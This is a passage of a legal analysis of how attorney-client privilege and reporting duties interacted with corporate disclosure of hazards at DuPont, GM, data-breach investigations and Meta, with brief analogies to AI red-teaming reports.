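The tobacco companies claimed privilege when opponents in lawsuits asked for documents. DuPont, a chemical manufacturer, and General Motors (GM) were also legally required to report certain hazards to a federal regulator without being asked. DuPont's regulator was the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and GM's was the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). EPA learned of DuPont's earliest findings about 20 years late, from an opposing lawyer. GM reported a deadly defect about 20 months late. Privilege could not have excused either delay, because it does not cover facts, but lawyers' handling of crash claims helped prolong the delay at GM.

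### What DuPont knew about PFOA

From 1951 DuPont used perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA), also called C8, to make Teflon-related products at its Washington Works plant outside Parkersburg, West Virginia. PFOA accumulates in people, and the body takes more than four years to get rid of half of it. According to a settlement memorandum from EPA (2013), DuPont learned of the risks in stages:

- In 1981 it studied pregnant workers and their babies, and obtained the first direct human evidence that PFOA crosses the placenta.
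- In 1987 it understood that drinking water in homes near the plant exceeded its own guideline of 1 part per billion (ppb). Further tests in 1988 and 1991 confirmed this.
- In 1997 it obtained three studies in which rats had inhaled related chemicals.
- In the summer of 2004 it obtained blood results for twelve people living near the plant, ranging from 15.7 to 128 ppb. The average for the US population was about 5 ppb.

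EPA got the findings on pregnant workers and drinking water from Robert Bilott, a lawyer for the West Virginia farmer Wilbur Tennant, whose cattle had died. The Intercept's *Teflon Toxin Goes to Court* (2015) reports that DuPont had dumped 7,100 tons of contaminated sludge in a landfill near the stream where the cows drank. A company study left this out and blamed Tennant for feeding the animals badly. Bilott obtained more than 100 documents through discovery in Tennant's lawsuit and sent them to regulators in March 2001, according to The Intercept. EPA's memorandum attributes the documents to a class action, but residents seem to have filed that suit only later in the year.

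### The duty to report a substantial risk

Section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act requires anyone who makes, processes or distributes a chemical to inform EPA immediately if they obtain information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical presents a substantial risk to health or the environment. They do not have to report if they know that EPA already has adequate information. The duty begins when a company obtains the information, so the company cannot postpone reporting by asking its lawyers to study the question.

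Companies could still dispute what counted as "substantial". DuPont was prepared to argue that the 1981 results only confirmed animal data it had already submitted. EPA considered the results highly significant because it had no other human data on the point. For the water tests, DuPont relied on a 1990s EPA programme that let companies settle past reporting failures. The judge who heard the dispute wrote that she had "great difficulty making sense" of the programme's terms.

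EPA filed its first complaint in July 2004 and settled in December 2005. The settlement covered eight counts, seven of them under section 8(e). One of those seven alleged that DuPont had failed to report the twelve residents' blood results, which it received about three weeks after EPA filed its first complaint. The eighth count concerned a 1997 request for "known toxicological information", made under the plant's waste permit. DuPont had answered that request without mentioning the 1981 results.

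DuPont paid $10.25 million and agreed to spend another $6.25 million on two projects, one on how its products break down into PFOA and one on chemical safety in local schools. A spokesperson said the company had interpreted the reporting rules differently, and DuPont admitted no liability, according to *DuPont PFOA Settlement Includes $16.5 Million in Fines, Upgrades* (2005).

The law allowed a far larger penalty. Daily fines for nearly twenty years of silence about the 1981 results alone came to $183.8 million. EPA expected to win, but it calculated that its penalty policy would reduce that figure to $6.1 million if a judge decided that the silence had not "directly disrupted" its work. If a five-year time limit applied, the maximum would be $16.6 million. Such a limit favours a company that conceals a finding for long enough, because the company can no longer be fined for the early years.

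### The DuPont lawyers' messages

In November 2000, before the residents sued, DuPont's in-house lawyer John Bowman warned that the company would "spend millions to defend these lawsuits" and might face punitive damages. He recommended "getting out in front and acting responsibly". He admitted that DuPont's story was "not a good one", because it had increased its emissions into the river despite internal commitments to reduce them. He and another in-house lawyer, Bernard Reilly, had failed to get company officials to discuss the subject seriously, according to the Associated Press' *Court unseals memos concerning suit over chemical contamination*.

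DuPont accidentally gave Bowman's message and two other documents to the residents' lawyers during discovery, then claimed privilege over them. The residents argued that DuPont had waived the privilege by handing them over. In May 2004 West Virginia's highest court voted 5–0 to unseal all three (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Supreme Court unseals DuPont legal memos in chemical suit*, 2004). The judges issued no opinion, so the decision gives other courts little guidance. Companies now often guard against such mistakes with clawback agreements.

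Bowman's message looks like ordinary legal advice, and the privilege probably covered it until the mistake. DuPont had a weaker claim to privilege over the "Win for DuPont" memo, whose goals included keeping the issue "out of press as much as possible". Lawyers' help in writing a publicity plan does not make it legal advice. But the memo also called for research on a judge hearing a related case, which is closer to trial preparation. Without a court opinion, nobody can say whether DuPont claimed more privilege than the law allowed.

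Reilly (2001) put "Privileged Communication" in the subject line of an email about a meeting with state environmental regulators, and a minute later forwarded it outside the company. Whether the email was privileged is similarly uncertain. It could still be privileged if the recipients were consultants helping him give legal advice, but not if they were doing ordinary environmental work.

### The GM ignition switch

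GM's defect was in the ignition switch of the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several other small cars. The key turned so easily that a heavy key ring or a driver's knee could move it out of the "run" position while the car was moving. The engine then stopped, the driver lost power steering and power brakes, and the airbags might not inflate in a crash.

GM admitted the history of its faulty ignition switch in a 2015 agreement with federal prosecutors, who attached the agreement to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Verified Complaint* (2015). Tests in 2001 and early 2002 showed that the switch did not meet GM's own specification, but the engineer in charge approved it anyway. After drivers complained of stalling, GM rejected several remedies in 2004 and 2005, including a change to the key that would have cost less than a dollar a car. Its engineers had decided that stalling was not a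 safety problem. In April 2006 the switch engineer ordered a stronger part for new cars but kept the old part number, which later made it hard for investigators to work out why newer cars were unaffected.

GM has acknowledged 15 deaths in crashes where the ignition switch may have stopped the airbags from inflating, and others have alleged many more. In February 2007, a Wisconsin police officer noted that the switch position had apparently disabled the airbags in a Cobalt crash that killed two teenagers. Researchers at Indiana University reached the same conclusion that April. GM's investigators did not establish the connection between the switch and the airbags until 2012.

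### What GM's lawyers learned from crash claims

From 2007, an airbag engineer who worked mainly with GM's lawyers kept track of Cobalt crashes in which the airbags had failed. By early 2011, some of the lawyers had realized that several of these crashes involved an "anomaly" in the ignition switch, though nobody yet knew its cause. In July they took the unusual step of calling a meeting with the group that investigated defects in cars already on the road. The group assigned an investigator, but he had made little progress by March 2012, when a GM lawyer called a second meeting.

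Meanwhile GM settled claims one at a time. Its outside law firm, King & Spalding, wrote an evaluation of each case. Judge Jesse Furman described several of these evaluations in *In re General Motors LLC Ignition Switch Litigation* (2015). In 2010 and 2011 the firm reported the anomaly in two crashes, one fatal, and advised GM to settle because a jury might award a large sum. GM settled both confidentially, so other owners of the same cars could learn nothing from the settlements. GM later counted 22 crashes of this kind between July 2005 and September 2012.

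GM's engineers found the cause in the spring of 2012. At a salvage yard, one of them noticed how easily an old Cobalt's switch turned, and a colleague bought scales for weighing fish from a bait shop to measure the force needed to turn it. Tests with better equipment confirmed the result in May. In July a newly hired lawyer asked colleagues why GM had not recalled the Cobalt. They said the engineers were still working on a solution, and the lawyer took this to mean that the legal department had done all it could.

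In 2013 the lawyers' involvement slowed the investigation. The parents of Jennifer Brooke Melton, who had died in a Cobalt in Georgia, were suing GM. In April their lawyer showed the switch engineer x-rays indicating that GM had changed the part. The engineer denied knowing of any change, but took two switches apart the next day and saw the difference. He recalled that his superiors advised him to let the legal department handle the matter.

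A GM lawyer then hired an outside expert for the Melton case. GM's defect investigator understood that he should stop his own work until the expert had finished. He heard the expert's conclusions only after the case had settled. In June, while he waited, a 23-year-old man died in Quebec in a Cobalt whose airbag had failed. In July, King & Spalding warned that the Meltons' lawyer could argue compellingly that GM had done essentially nothing about the defect for nine years. GM settled for $5 million and recalled the first cars in February 2014.

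### When a carmaker must report a defect

The duty on carmakers begins later than the one on chemical companies. NHTSA's *Consent Order* (2014) explains that a manufacturer must notify the agency within five working days after it learns of a defect and decides "in good faith" that the defect is related to safety. This gives companies a reason to delay the decision. At GM, no employee could report a defect to NHTSA until a committee of three vice presidents had decided that one existed. In 2012, staff kept the switch out of the formal process that led to the committee because they wanted a complete explanation, an affordable repair and enough spare parts before they told anyone.

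The delay did not protect GM from liability. GM admitted in May 2014 that it had broken the five-day rule, and prosecutors later measured the delay from the spring of 2012, when certain employees knew of the danger. The consent order also barred GM from postponing a recall meeting on the grounds that it had not yet found the precise cause or a remedy. The newer reporting duties for AI developers raise the same question of whether the deadline runs from the company's own conclusion.

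GM had also trained staff to avoid words that might show it knew of a danger. A 2008 presentation, which NHTSA attached to the order, advised against "defect", "dangerous" and "safety", as well as "deathtrap" and "Kevorkianesque". Employees were to write "issue, condition, matter" instead of "problem". The presentation included examples of carmakers' internal memos, one of which lawyers had used at a trial. Some of its advice was sensible, such as giving the length of a crack instead of saying that a part had failed. But an investigator searching the files for a "safety defect" could miss the relevant records even if GM handed over every document. The order required GM to disavow this kind of advice in its training.

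### The Valukas report and its interview notes

After the first recall, when prosecutors were already investigating, GM hired Anton Valukas, chairman of the law firm Jenner & Block, to find out why the recall had taken so long. His team collected 41 million documents and interviewed 230 people in 70 days. Valukas (2014) marked every page of *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* as privileged, but GM still gave the report to Congress, the Justice Department and NHTSA. NHTSA had required a copy in the consent order, and it then published the report with personal details removed.

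Valukas concluded that engineers and lawyers who knew of the danger had not told top managers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Court Curbs Deposition of Lawyer in GM Switch Case* (2015). GM dismissed 15 employees, including a senior product-liability lawyer, according to *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014) by NAFUSA, an association of former federal prosecutors.

Plaintiffs suing GM asked for the lawyers' notes and memoranda of the interviews. In January 2015 Furman ruled that both attorney-client privilege and work-product protection covered them. The plaintiffs pointed out that GM's chief executive had promised Congress to share everything related to safety, but Furman answered that the promise covered the findings but not the conversations behind them. The lawyers had told each witness that the interview was confidential and was meant to help them advise GM, and they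 had never given the notes to any agency.

The plaintiffs also argued that the investigation served business purposes, since the report consisted mostly of facts and recommendations about management. Valukas had told a Senate committee that his job was "to find the facts" (*Examining Accountability and Corporate Culture in Wake of the GM Recalls*, 2014). Furman accepted that GM wanted to correct its procedures and reassure the public. But he followed Kavanaugh's test from *Kellogg*, under which legal advice need only be one of the significant purposes of an investigation. GM plainly needed legal advice, because it faced a criminal investigation and many lawsuits. McGuireWoods' *Game Changer?* describes this standard as company-friendly and says that most courts use a stricter one.

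Publishing the report did not waive protection for the notes. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 502, giving a document to a federal agency waives protection for other material on the same subject only if the disclosure was intentional and fairness requires considering the documents together. Furman found no unfairness, because GM had not used the report to its advantage in court and was producing millions of other pages. The plaintiffs could also question the witnesses themselves. Furman ordered GM to name everyone Valukas's team had interviewed, and allowed the plaintiffs to ask again for the notes from an interview if the witness died or refused to testify.

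The ruling is sound under *Upjohn*, but it prevents readers of the report from comparing its account with what the witnesses said. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, complained to Valukas that he had written "a corporate defense against criminal charges" and had ignored injury and death reports that revealed the problem as early as 2004. GM itself had sent those reports to NHTSA, so the regulator had some of the raw data but not GM's explanation of it. Valukas was one of GM's defence lawyers, and the prosecutors addressed their 2015 agreement to him. The prosecutors also praised GM for a "swift and robust" investigation and for steadily supplying facts.

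ACC Docket, a journal for in-house lawyers, asked whether the report was fair to blame GM's lawyers for missing the trend in the claims. GM later admitted that its lawyers had twice raised the pattern with the defect investigators, which gives the lawyers a partial defence. It is harder to defend their conduct in 2013, when the investigator waited for an expert hired to help with a lawsuit.

### The letters from outside counsel

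The plaintiffs tried again after GM's agreement with prosecutors, this time for the records of GM's work with King & Spalding. They argued that the crime-fraud exception applied because GM had used the firm to conceal the defect through confidential settlements. In November 2015 Furman found probable cause to believe that GM had committed a crime or fraud, but he still refused to order disclosure because he saw no evidence that GM had intended these communications to further it. He wrote that the settlements may have delayed public knowledge of the defect, but that there is "an important distinction between effect and intent".

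GM had voluntarily produced most of its correspondence with the firm, so Furman could read it. The lawyers had discussed juries and damages but apparently had not mentioned NHTSA or the duty to report. Furman took this as a sign that nobody had settled the cases to deceive the regulator. The omission also suggests that lawyers could assess a lethal fault several times purely as a litigation risk.

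Privilege validly protected the Valukas interview notes, and the plaintiffs could recover some of the information by questioning witnesses. When a company claims privilege too broadly, as the tobacco companies did, a judge can read the documents and order their release. Neither remedy would have helped in 2013, when GM's investigator stopped work. GM did not have to claim privilege to keep the expert's findings within the Melton case, and no judge could review that decision. The reporting duty mattered because outsiders cannot demand a finding they don't know exists.

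### Whether the penalties were large enough

In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA $35 million, the largest penalty until then from an NHTSA recall investigation, according to ABA Journal's *GM to pay record $35M civil penalty for delayed action*. The law allowed up to $7,000 for each car but capped the total at $35 million, or about $16 for each of the 2.19 million cars recalled. Without the cap, the maximum would have exceeded $15 billion.

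The cap also removed GM's incentive under this law to report quickly once it was late. At $7,000 per car, 5,000 unreported cars were enough to reach the cap, so waiting another year would not have increased the fine. Fines under section 8(e) grow every day, which is a better incentive, though DuPont's settlement shows that a company can pay much less than the total.

GM's larger payment came under other laws, because Congress had set no criminal penalty for failing to report a vehicle defect. Prosecutors instead charged GM with concealing facts from NHTSA and with wire fraud. While the switch defect remained secret, GM staff had given NHTSA misleading presentations about how quickly the company handled defects, and dealers had sold about 800 used cars that GM certified as safe. In September 2015 GM agreed to forfeit $900 million, and prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after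 three years if it complied. Prosecutors would have had a harder case if GM had said nothing. They also gave the company credit for volunteering privileged documents, so the prospect of a large criminal penalty can persuade a company to disclose what a court would let it withhold.

EPA believed that DuPont's penalty would deter other companies, and reported a significant increase in submissions from industry after July 2004. EPA gave no figures, and the increase began before anyone knew how much DuPont would pay, so the lawsuit alone may have prompted it. DuPont had already settled three reporting violations under the same act. Private claims eventually cost far more than the penalty. In 2017, DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over the plant, settled more than 3,500 injury claims for $670.7 million, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Those claims followed a scientific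 panel's finding of a probable link between PFOA and six diseases.

GM's recalls rose to a record number, which one member of a U.S. Senate committee called "a good sign", but Congress, NHTSA and prosecutors were all scrutinizing GM at the time, so the rise is weak evidence of the effect of the $35 million penalty alone. The consent order also required GM to send NHTSA a monthly list, for a year, of every safety issue under investigation in cars already on the road, whether or not GM had decided the issue was a defect. This requirement probably did more than the penalty to speed up reporting.

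## Data-breach reports commissioned by lawyers

GM's defect investigator stopped work while he waited for an expert whom lawyers had hired for a lawsuit. Companies that suspect a data breach often put a law firm in charge of the technical investigation from the start, and the law firm brings in a cybersecurity company to find out what happened. Outside lawyers directed 49% of the investigations that one such company, CrowdStrike, carried out in 2020, according to Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023).

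After a data breach, people whose data hackers took sue and ask for the investigators' report. The court rulings on these requests are the closest tested precedent for reports on AI red-teaming. In both settings, outside experts examine a technical system's weaknesses under a contract signed by a law firm, and the company also needs the findings to fix the system. The comparison is imperfect because a breach has usually caused harm before the lawyers get involved, so the company can easily foresee a lawsuit, whereas red-teamers often test a model that has not yet harmed anyone.

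### Five rulings compared

Two of the best-known rulings favoured the company. *In re Target Corporation Customer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2015) concerned a retailer, and *In re Experian Data Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, 2017) concerned a credit bureau.

Three later rulings ordered disclosure. *In re Capital One Consumer Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia, 2020) involved a bank. *Guo Wengui v. Clark Hill, PLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2021) involved a law firm sued by a former client. *In re Rutter's Data Security Breach Litigation* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Pennsylvania, 2021) involved a chain of convenience stores.

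| Company | Who hired the investigators | Who paid | Who received the findings | Would the company have had a similar report anyway? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Outside lawyers engaged one Verizon team; a second team worked for the card brands | Not stated | Target's lawyers and a task force that supported them | No, because a separate investigation served the business | Mostly protected |
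| Experian | The law firm Jones Day hired Mandiant | Not stated | Jones Day, in-house lawyers and, in redacted form, a client's lawyers | No | Protected |
| Capital One | The bank and its law firm, Debevoise & Plimpton, signed with Mandiant, which the bank already had on retainer | The bank, from business and cybersecurity funds later relabelled as legal | Debevoise, then the legal department, the board, about 50 employees, four regulators and an accountant | Yes | Disclosed |
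| Clark Hill | Its outside law firm hired Duff & Phelps | Not stated | Lawyers, firm leaders, IT staff and the FBI | Yes | Disclosed |
| Rutter's | The law firm BakerHostetler hired Kroll | Rutter's, directly | Rutter's | Yes, according to its own witness | Disclosed |

A law firm helped hire the investigators in every case, so its involvement cannot explain why three companies lost. How the investigators were paid explains little either, since only two of the judges discussed it. Payment did count against Capital One, which had classed Mandiant's retainer as a "business critical" expense. When the retainer ran out, the bank paid from its cybersecurity budget and later reclassified the payments as legal expenses. The law firm Willkie (2020) dates the reclassification to December 2019, more than four months after customers began suing.

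Some lawyers have changed who pays the investigators. One told Schwarcz and colleagues that after the Capital One ruling the law firm sometimes paid them itself, once the client had reimbursed it. A judge who considers why the company wanted the report will probably give this little weight, because the company's reasons are the same whoever pays.

### How judges decide what the company would have written anyway

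The rulings depended mainly on the last part of the "because of" test for work product, which asks whether the company would have produced a substantially similar document without the prospect of a lawsuit. The company has to prove that it would not have. This is difficult because an investigation without that prospect never took place, so judges look for evidence of what it would have been.

In Capital One's case, the evidence was its contract with Mandiant. The bank had signed a general agreement with Mandiant in November 2015, and in January 2019 it arranged for incident response, analysis of logs and malware, and help with repairs in an emergency. That July it confirmed a breach that exposed the personal data of some 100 million customers. It hired Debevoise, and four days later the three parties signed a letter under which Mandiant would do the same kinds of work "as directed by counsel".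 The letter kept the earlier payment terms, but Mandiant would now deliver its findings to Debevoise. An addendum later included penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a system to find its weak points.

Judge Anthony Trenga agreed that Capital One had faced a real likelihood of lawsuits when Mandiant began work. He still ordered disclosure of Mandiant's report because the bank had not shown that its lawyers' involvement changed it. Magistrate Judge John Anderson had reached the same conclusion a month earlier. In a passage quoted by the law firm Severson & Werson, Anderson found no evidence that the bank would not have called on Mandiant under the old contract and received a written account of how the hacker got in.

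The bank argued that an investigation for business purposes would have focused on repairs, whereas the lawyers wanted to know about causes that might make the bank liable. Trenga found this "hollow", since the old contract already required Mandiant to investigate the facts on which any liability would depend. The bank also pointed to a short report by its own cybersecurity staff as an example of what it would otherwise have had, but nothing suggested that Mandiant would have written one as short. Trenga's reasoning is persuasive on these facts, because a company that has paid in advance for an emergency report can hardly say that it wanted the report only because of a lawsuit.

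Rutter's lost largely because of testimony from Bernard Frazer, its vice president of technology, who had signed the agreement with Kroll. He said that he was not contemplating lawsuits while Kroll worked and knew of nobody at the company who was. The company also accepted that Kroll would have investigated whether or not anyone sued. Frazer separately declared that the report would have been substantially different without the threat of litigation or the duty to notify people affected. Magistrate Judge Karoline Mehalchick discounted this because work-product protection depends on anticipated litigation, not on a duty to notify customers.

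Mehalchick also relied on the contract, which described Kroll's task as finding out whether anyone had compromised sensitive data. She concluded that a company that does not yet know whether a breach has occurred cannot believe that litigation will result. This seems too strict, since a company can reasonably fear a lawsuit while it is still checking. But if other judges follow her, the first investigation of any suspected failure will rarely qualify as work product.

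Judges had rejected similar claims before 2020. Mandiant was already reviewing the health insurer Premera's systems when Premera discovered its breach. The judge found that the only apparent change afterwards was that outside lawyers supervised Mandiant. Dominion Dental, another insurer, had arranged for Mandiant's services almost a year before it discovered its breach. It then told customers about the investigation to reassure them, and the judge counted this against its claim too. By 2021 only a handful of companies had protected their breach investigations as work product, according to McGuireWoods' *Another Company Loses a Data Breach Investigation Work Product Claim*.

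### Separate investigations

Target had more success claiming privilege because it had a separate investigation that served its business. One Verizon team examined the breach for several credit card brands, and Target conducted its own ordinary inquiry. Target's outside lawyers engaged a second Verizon team to help them give legal advice. The two teams did not discuss the substance of the lawyers' investigation with each other. Target also set up a task force to explain the breach to its lawyers.

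The banks suing Target argued that the company would have had to investigate anyway to satisfy customers and prevent another breach. Magistrate Judge Jeffrey Keyes privately read a sample of the disputed material and accepted that the task force had focused on informing the lawyers. He also noted that the banks already had the card-brand report and copies of the affected systems, so they could work out for themselves how the hackers got in. But he ordered Target to disclose its chief executive's updates to the board, which discussed business interests and contained no legal advice.

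In the Target case, Keyes ruled only on emails and expressly left every other entry on Target's privilege log undecided. The case therefore supports keeping legal and business investigations separate. It gives less support for withholding a complete technical report, though lawyers often cite it as protection for forensic reports.

Clark Hill also argued that its usual cybersecurity vendor, eSentire, had investigated the attack for the business while Duff & Phelps worked for the outside lawyers. Judge James Boasberg found little evidence of two separate investigations. Records of eSentire's work stopped on 14 September 2017, two days after the attack began, and Duff & Phelps arrived on site late that evening. An internal email referred to Duff & Phelps staff as "the incident response team". There was no evidence that eSentire had produced findings of its own.

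Clark Hill had also undermined its own case. When Guo Wengui, the former client, asked in writing why the attack had happened, the firm replied that its understanding came solely from outside lawyers and their consultants, and claimed privilege over it. This reply implied that the firm had learned nothing about the cause from eSentire. Accepting the claim would also have made the facts of the attack privileged simply because the firm had arranged to learn them through lawyers. Boasberg ordered the firm to answer the question.

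### Recipients and advice on repairs

Judges treat the people who read a report as evidence of why the company wanted it. This evidence is imperfect, because a company may commission a report for a lawsuit and later find other uses for it. Trenga wrote that the magistrate had used the wide distribution of Mandiant's report only to confirm the bank's business need for it, not as a waiver. Clark Hill's general counsel said that the firm's report had helped with "any issues", including potential litigation, which suggested that litigation was only one of them.

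A report's content also matters. The report for Clark Hill contained pages of specific advice on improving its security. Boasberg concluded that the firm really wanted Duff & Phelps' expertise in cybersecurity, so attorney–client privilege did not apply either. That privilege can cover a consultant who helps a lawyer understand the client's information, as an accountant does in a tax case, but not when the client wants the consultant's own advice. Recommendations do not always rule out protection, however. In 2021 a Maryland court protected IBM's work for the hotel company Marriott, which included recommendations, because IBM had helped the lawyers with a narrow problem about regulators and expected lawsuits.

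Experian successfully claimed protection for its data-breach report, in part because it restricted who saw the full version. Jones Day hired Mandiant, received its report and passed it to Experian's in-house lawyers. Neither the incident response team nor the people repairing the affected systems received the full report. Judge Andrew Guilford reasoned that they would have received it if its main use had been internal investigation or repair. T-Mobile's lawyers received a redacted copy, but this did not waive protection because Experian and T-Mobile had already agreed to defend expected lawsuits jointly.

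The ruling is hard to reconcile with the later ones. Experian had legal duties to investigate breaches and a contractual duty to T-Mobile to investigate and repair them, so it would probably have needed some report anyway. Mandiant had also done a very similar analysis for Experian in 2013, but Guilford treated it as a separate job and did not protect that report. Trenga later observed that Guilford had not examined in detail how the two jobs differed. The legal tests also varied. In California a document can qualify for protection even if litigation was only a secondary motive, whereas Trenga looked for the "driving force" behind the report and Mehalchick for its "primary motivating purpose".

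The cases favour a company that can prove its lawyers commissioned different work from what the business needed, and that kept the results mainly with the lawyers. An existing contract for the same work, repair advice and wide distribution all weaken its position. Opponents who can examine copies of the affected computers will also struggle to show a substantial need for the report. Guilford held that the cost of hiring their own expert did not establish that need.

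Companies have an even weaker claim to privilege over security tests done before a breach. Premera tried to withhold technology audits from 2013 and 2014, but the judge held that they were normal business functions and that a lawyer's supervision did not change this. In a case against the restaurant company Arby's, however, a court protected a consultant's communications because lawyers had hired the consultant solely to help them judge whether Arby's met a payment-card security standard. Red-teaming an AI model before its release is more like pre-breach tests than a breach investigation.

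### In re FirstEnergy

The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, was much more willing to protect internal investigations from disclosure in *In re FirstEnergy* (2025). Two law firms had carried out separate investigations after federal agents arrested Larry Householder, the speaker of the Ohio House, in a bribery case involving the utility FirstEnergy. Shareholders suing for securities fraud asked for the records, and the trial judge had ordered FirstEnergy to produce them. The judge reasoned that the company had "initiated the investigations for business advice, not legal advice" and later used the results for business decisions, according to the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Wachtell Lipton Discusses Sixth Circuit Decision on Privilege and Work-Product Protections* (2025).

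On 3 October 2025 the Sixth Circuit cancelled the order by mandamus, an unusual step in which a higher court corrects a judge before the case has ended. It justified the step by the need for "predictable and certain" standards (Goldstein and Kutcher, *6th Circ. FirstEnergy Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges*, 2025). The court held that both attorney–client privilege and work-product protection applied, writing that "there is no such thing as legal advice without facts" (quoted in Mondaq, *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege Protections During Internal Investigations*).

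The court also held that a company does not lose protection by later using the results for business, and it rejected broad claims of waiver, according to McGuireWoods' *Sixth Circuit Reaffirms Privilege and Work Product Principles for High-Stakes Internal Investigations* (2025). Mealey's *6th Circuit Won't Rehear Decision Vacating Deposition Order Against FirstEnergy* (2025) reports that the ruling covers testimony about the investigations as well as documents. The ruling stands because the full court declined to reconsider it on 21 November, and no judge asked for a vote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Full Sixth Circuit Passes on FirstEnergy Investors' Info Bid* (2025).

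The Sixth Circuit's decision can help a company resist disclosure of a breach report. It weakens the argument that later business use shows the report had a business purpose from the outset. It also makes it harder to deny a report protection merely because it consists of facts, which was part of Mehalchick's reasoning on attorney–client privilege. A federal judge in the four states the Sixth Circuit covers could not simply repeat that reasoning.

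*FirstEnergy* does not overturn the breach cases. It does not bind the courts in Virginia, Washington or Pennsylvania that ordered disclosure. More importantly, FirstEnergy's lawyers were investigating possible crimes, a task for which companies ordinarily want lawyers, whereas a bank whose network has been hacked wants engineers even if nobody sues. The Sixth Circuit's case also involved no prepaid technical contract and no consultant who told staff how to repair a system. A company in Ohio with Capital One's contracts would have a better argument than Capital One had, but it would still need to explain why the old contract would not have produced the same report.

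### How lawyers changed the investigations

Schwarcz and colleagues studied how these rulings affected the investigations. Between 2020 and 2022 they held 69 video interviews, each 30 to 60 minutes long, with lawyers, forensic investigators, insurers, regulators and others. They started with law firms that appeared on several insurers' lists of approved lawyers, then added leading large firms and people recommended by interviewees. At least two of the three researchers attended each interview. They coded the lawyers' answers to 24 questions and sent a summary of their findings to all participants for comment.

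None of the 23 lawyers interviewed for one study always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half said they normally told investigators not to. Lawyers who specialized in breaches and got much of their work from insurers were the most likely to do so. Interviewees called some of these lawyers' firms "breach mills" because they handled thousands of incidents a year at low hourly rates and followed the same procedure each time.

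Lawyers also often told investigators not to recommend improvements, restricted their direct contact with the client's engineers, and limited who inside the company could see the findings. Some lawyers insisted on investigators who did not know the client's network. Insurers and regulators could rarely get anything in writing. One investigator described reporting to a company lawyer who specialized in real estate and knew nothing about the security standards for payment cards.

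Restricting who sees a breach report, or delivering its findings only orally, can make it harder for a company to learn from an attack. An engineer who never sees the findings cannot check whether a repair addresses them, and an oral briefing is of little use to whoever takes over the job two years later. Insurers lose evidence about which defences work. Plaintiffs also cannot obtain a report that was never written, as with R.J. Reynolds' work on nitrosamines.

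Law firms' published advice supports this part of the study. After the Clark Hill ruling, guidance on LexBlog advised companies to leave repair recommendations out of the lawyers' report and write one that "focuses on assisting counsel, not improving data security". The guidance assumed that a second investigation would meet the company's business needs. This is reasonable for a company that can afford two teams, but a smaller company may have only the lawyers' report.

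The study has limits, several of which its authors acknowledge. Interviews cannot establish how common a practice is or what caused it. The researchers did not record the conversations, because early discussions suggested that recording would put people off. They did not interview companies' own general counsel, who might have defended the restrictions or described other ways of passing on the findings. They also did not measure whether companies without written reports suffered more breaches afterwards. The evidence that lawyers discourage written reports is therefore stronger than the evidence that this makes companies less secure.

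Legal uncertainty may not be the only cause. A firm that handles thousands of breaches cheaply has a commercial reason to skip long reports, and Schwarcz and colleagues mention the cynical possibility that lawyers stress confidentiality partly because it keeps them in charge. Still, interviewees described the Capital One ruling as a turning point, after which lawyers became more cautious about putting findings in writing. The study found only limited evidence that such worries affected security work before a breach, even though the law protects that work least. Companies seem to tolerate some legal exposure for routine tests they need to run anyway.

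### Whether companies would investigate less without privilege

Defence lawyers argue that weaker protection would produce worse investigations. JD Supra's *Court Applies Work Product Protection* contends that forensic experts must be able to work without fear that a plaintiff's lawyer will misinterpret their reports. Capital One told Trenga that Anderson's order would encourage companies either to stop keeping investigators on retainer or to hire unfamiliar ones after a breach. Trenga replied that companies had other options, such as using different vendors, separate teams or different scopes of work.

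The interviews suggest that Capital One was partly right. Lawyers started choosing investigators with no earlier ties to the client, which protects a privilege claim but slows the work while the investigators learn the network. Trenga's suggestion of using different vendors may have encouraged this. The change does not mean that companies would stop investigating. A business that has lost control of its network has to find out how before it can safely continue, a point Boasberg relied on. The study's evidence is about what investigators wrote down and whom they told, and it shows that companies kept paying for investigations despite great legal uncertainty.

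Broader privilege would probably lead to more written reports, from which a company's engineers might learn more, but outsiders would learn less unless something else required disclosure. Schwarcz and colleagues propose addressing these problems separately, by protecting material from a breach investigation whether or not a lawyer took part and requiring the company to disclose specified forensic evidence and analysis. Companies would then have less reason to place lawyers between their engineers and the investigators. The proposal's effect would depend largely on how precisely the law defined the required disclosures, since a company could still keep sensitive conclusions out of any document it had to hand over.

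## Meta's research on teenagers and its lawyers' advice

Lawyers in the data-breach cases discouraged investigators from putting findings in writing. In a lawsuit over Instagram and Facebook, the District of Columbia accused Meta's lawyers of telling researchers to alter or drop studies of how the platforms affect teenagers. Three courts have considered whether Meta's opponents may read four documents in which researchers discussed that advice. A D.C. judge ordered Meta to hand them over in October 2025, but a federal magistrate judge and a state judge in California upheld Meta's claim of privilege in January 2026. The judges disagreed mainly about whether advice to change research is misconduct if nobody destroys or hides the original.

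### The lawsuits and the four documents

Newspaper reports about Meta, starting with The Wall Street Journal's in 2021, led a coalition of state attorneys general to investigate the company. In 2023, 29 states sued it in federal court in California, according to Ortutay's *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). They accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding this from the public. The District of Columbia sued separately in its Superior Court that October, under a local consumer protection law. By 6 October 2022, Meta was already facing federal multidistrict litigation, a procedure that puts similar lawsuits from around the country before one judge.

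The four documents date from 12 November 2022 to 7 July 2023, so researchers wrote all of them after the federal litigation began. Meta gave them to the District during discovery. The District's lawyers noticed that the documents might contain legal advice and alerted Meta, which clawed them back between March and August 2025. The District's lawyers then had to argue about them partly from memory.

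Judge Yvonne Williams read the documents privately. She described them in the D.C. Superior Court's *Order Granting the District's Opposed Motion for an Order Finding No Privilege*, dated 23 October 2025:

- In documents 1 and 2, researchers relayed advice to remove parts of their research showing that Meta knew teenagers were developmentally vulnerable. The stated reason was that government investigators could use the material.
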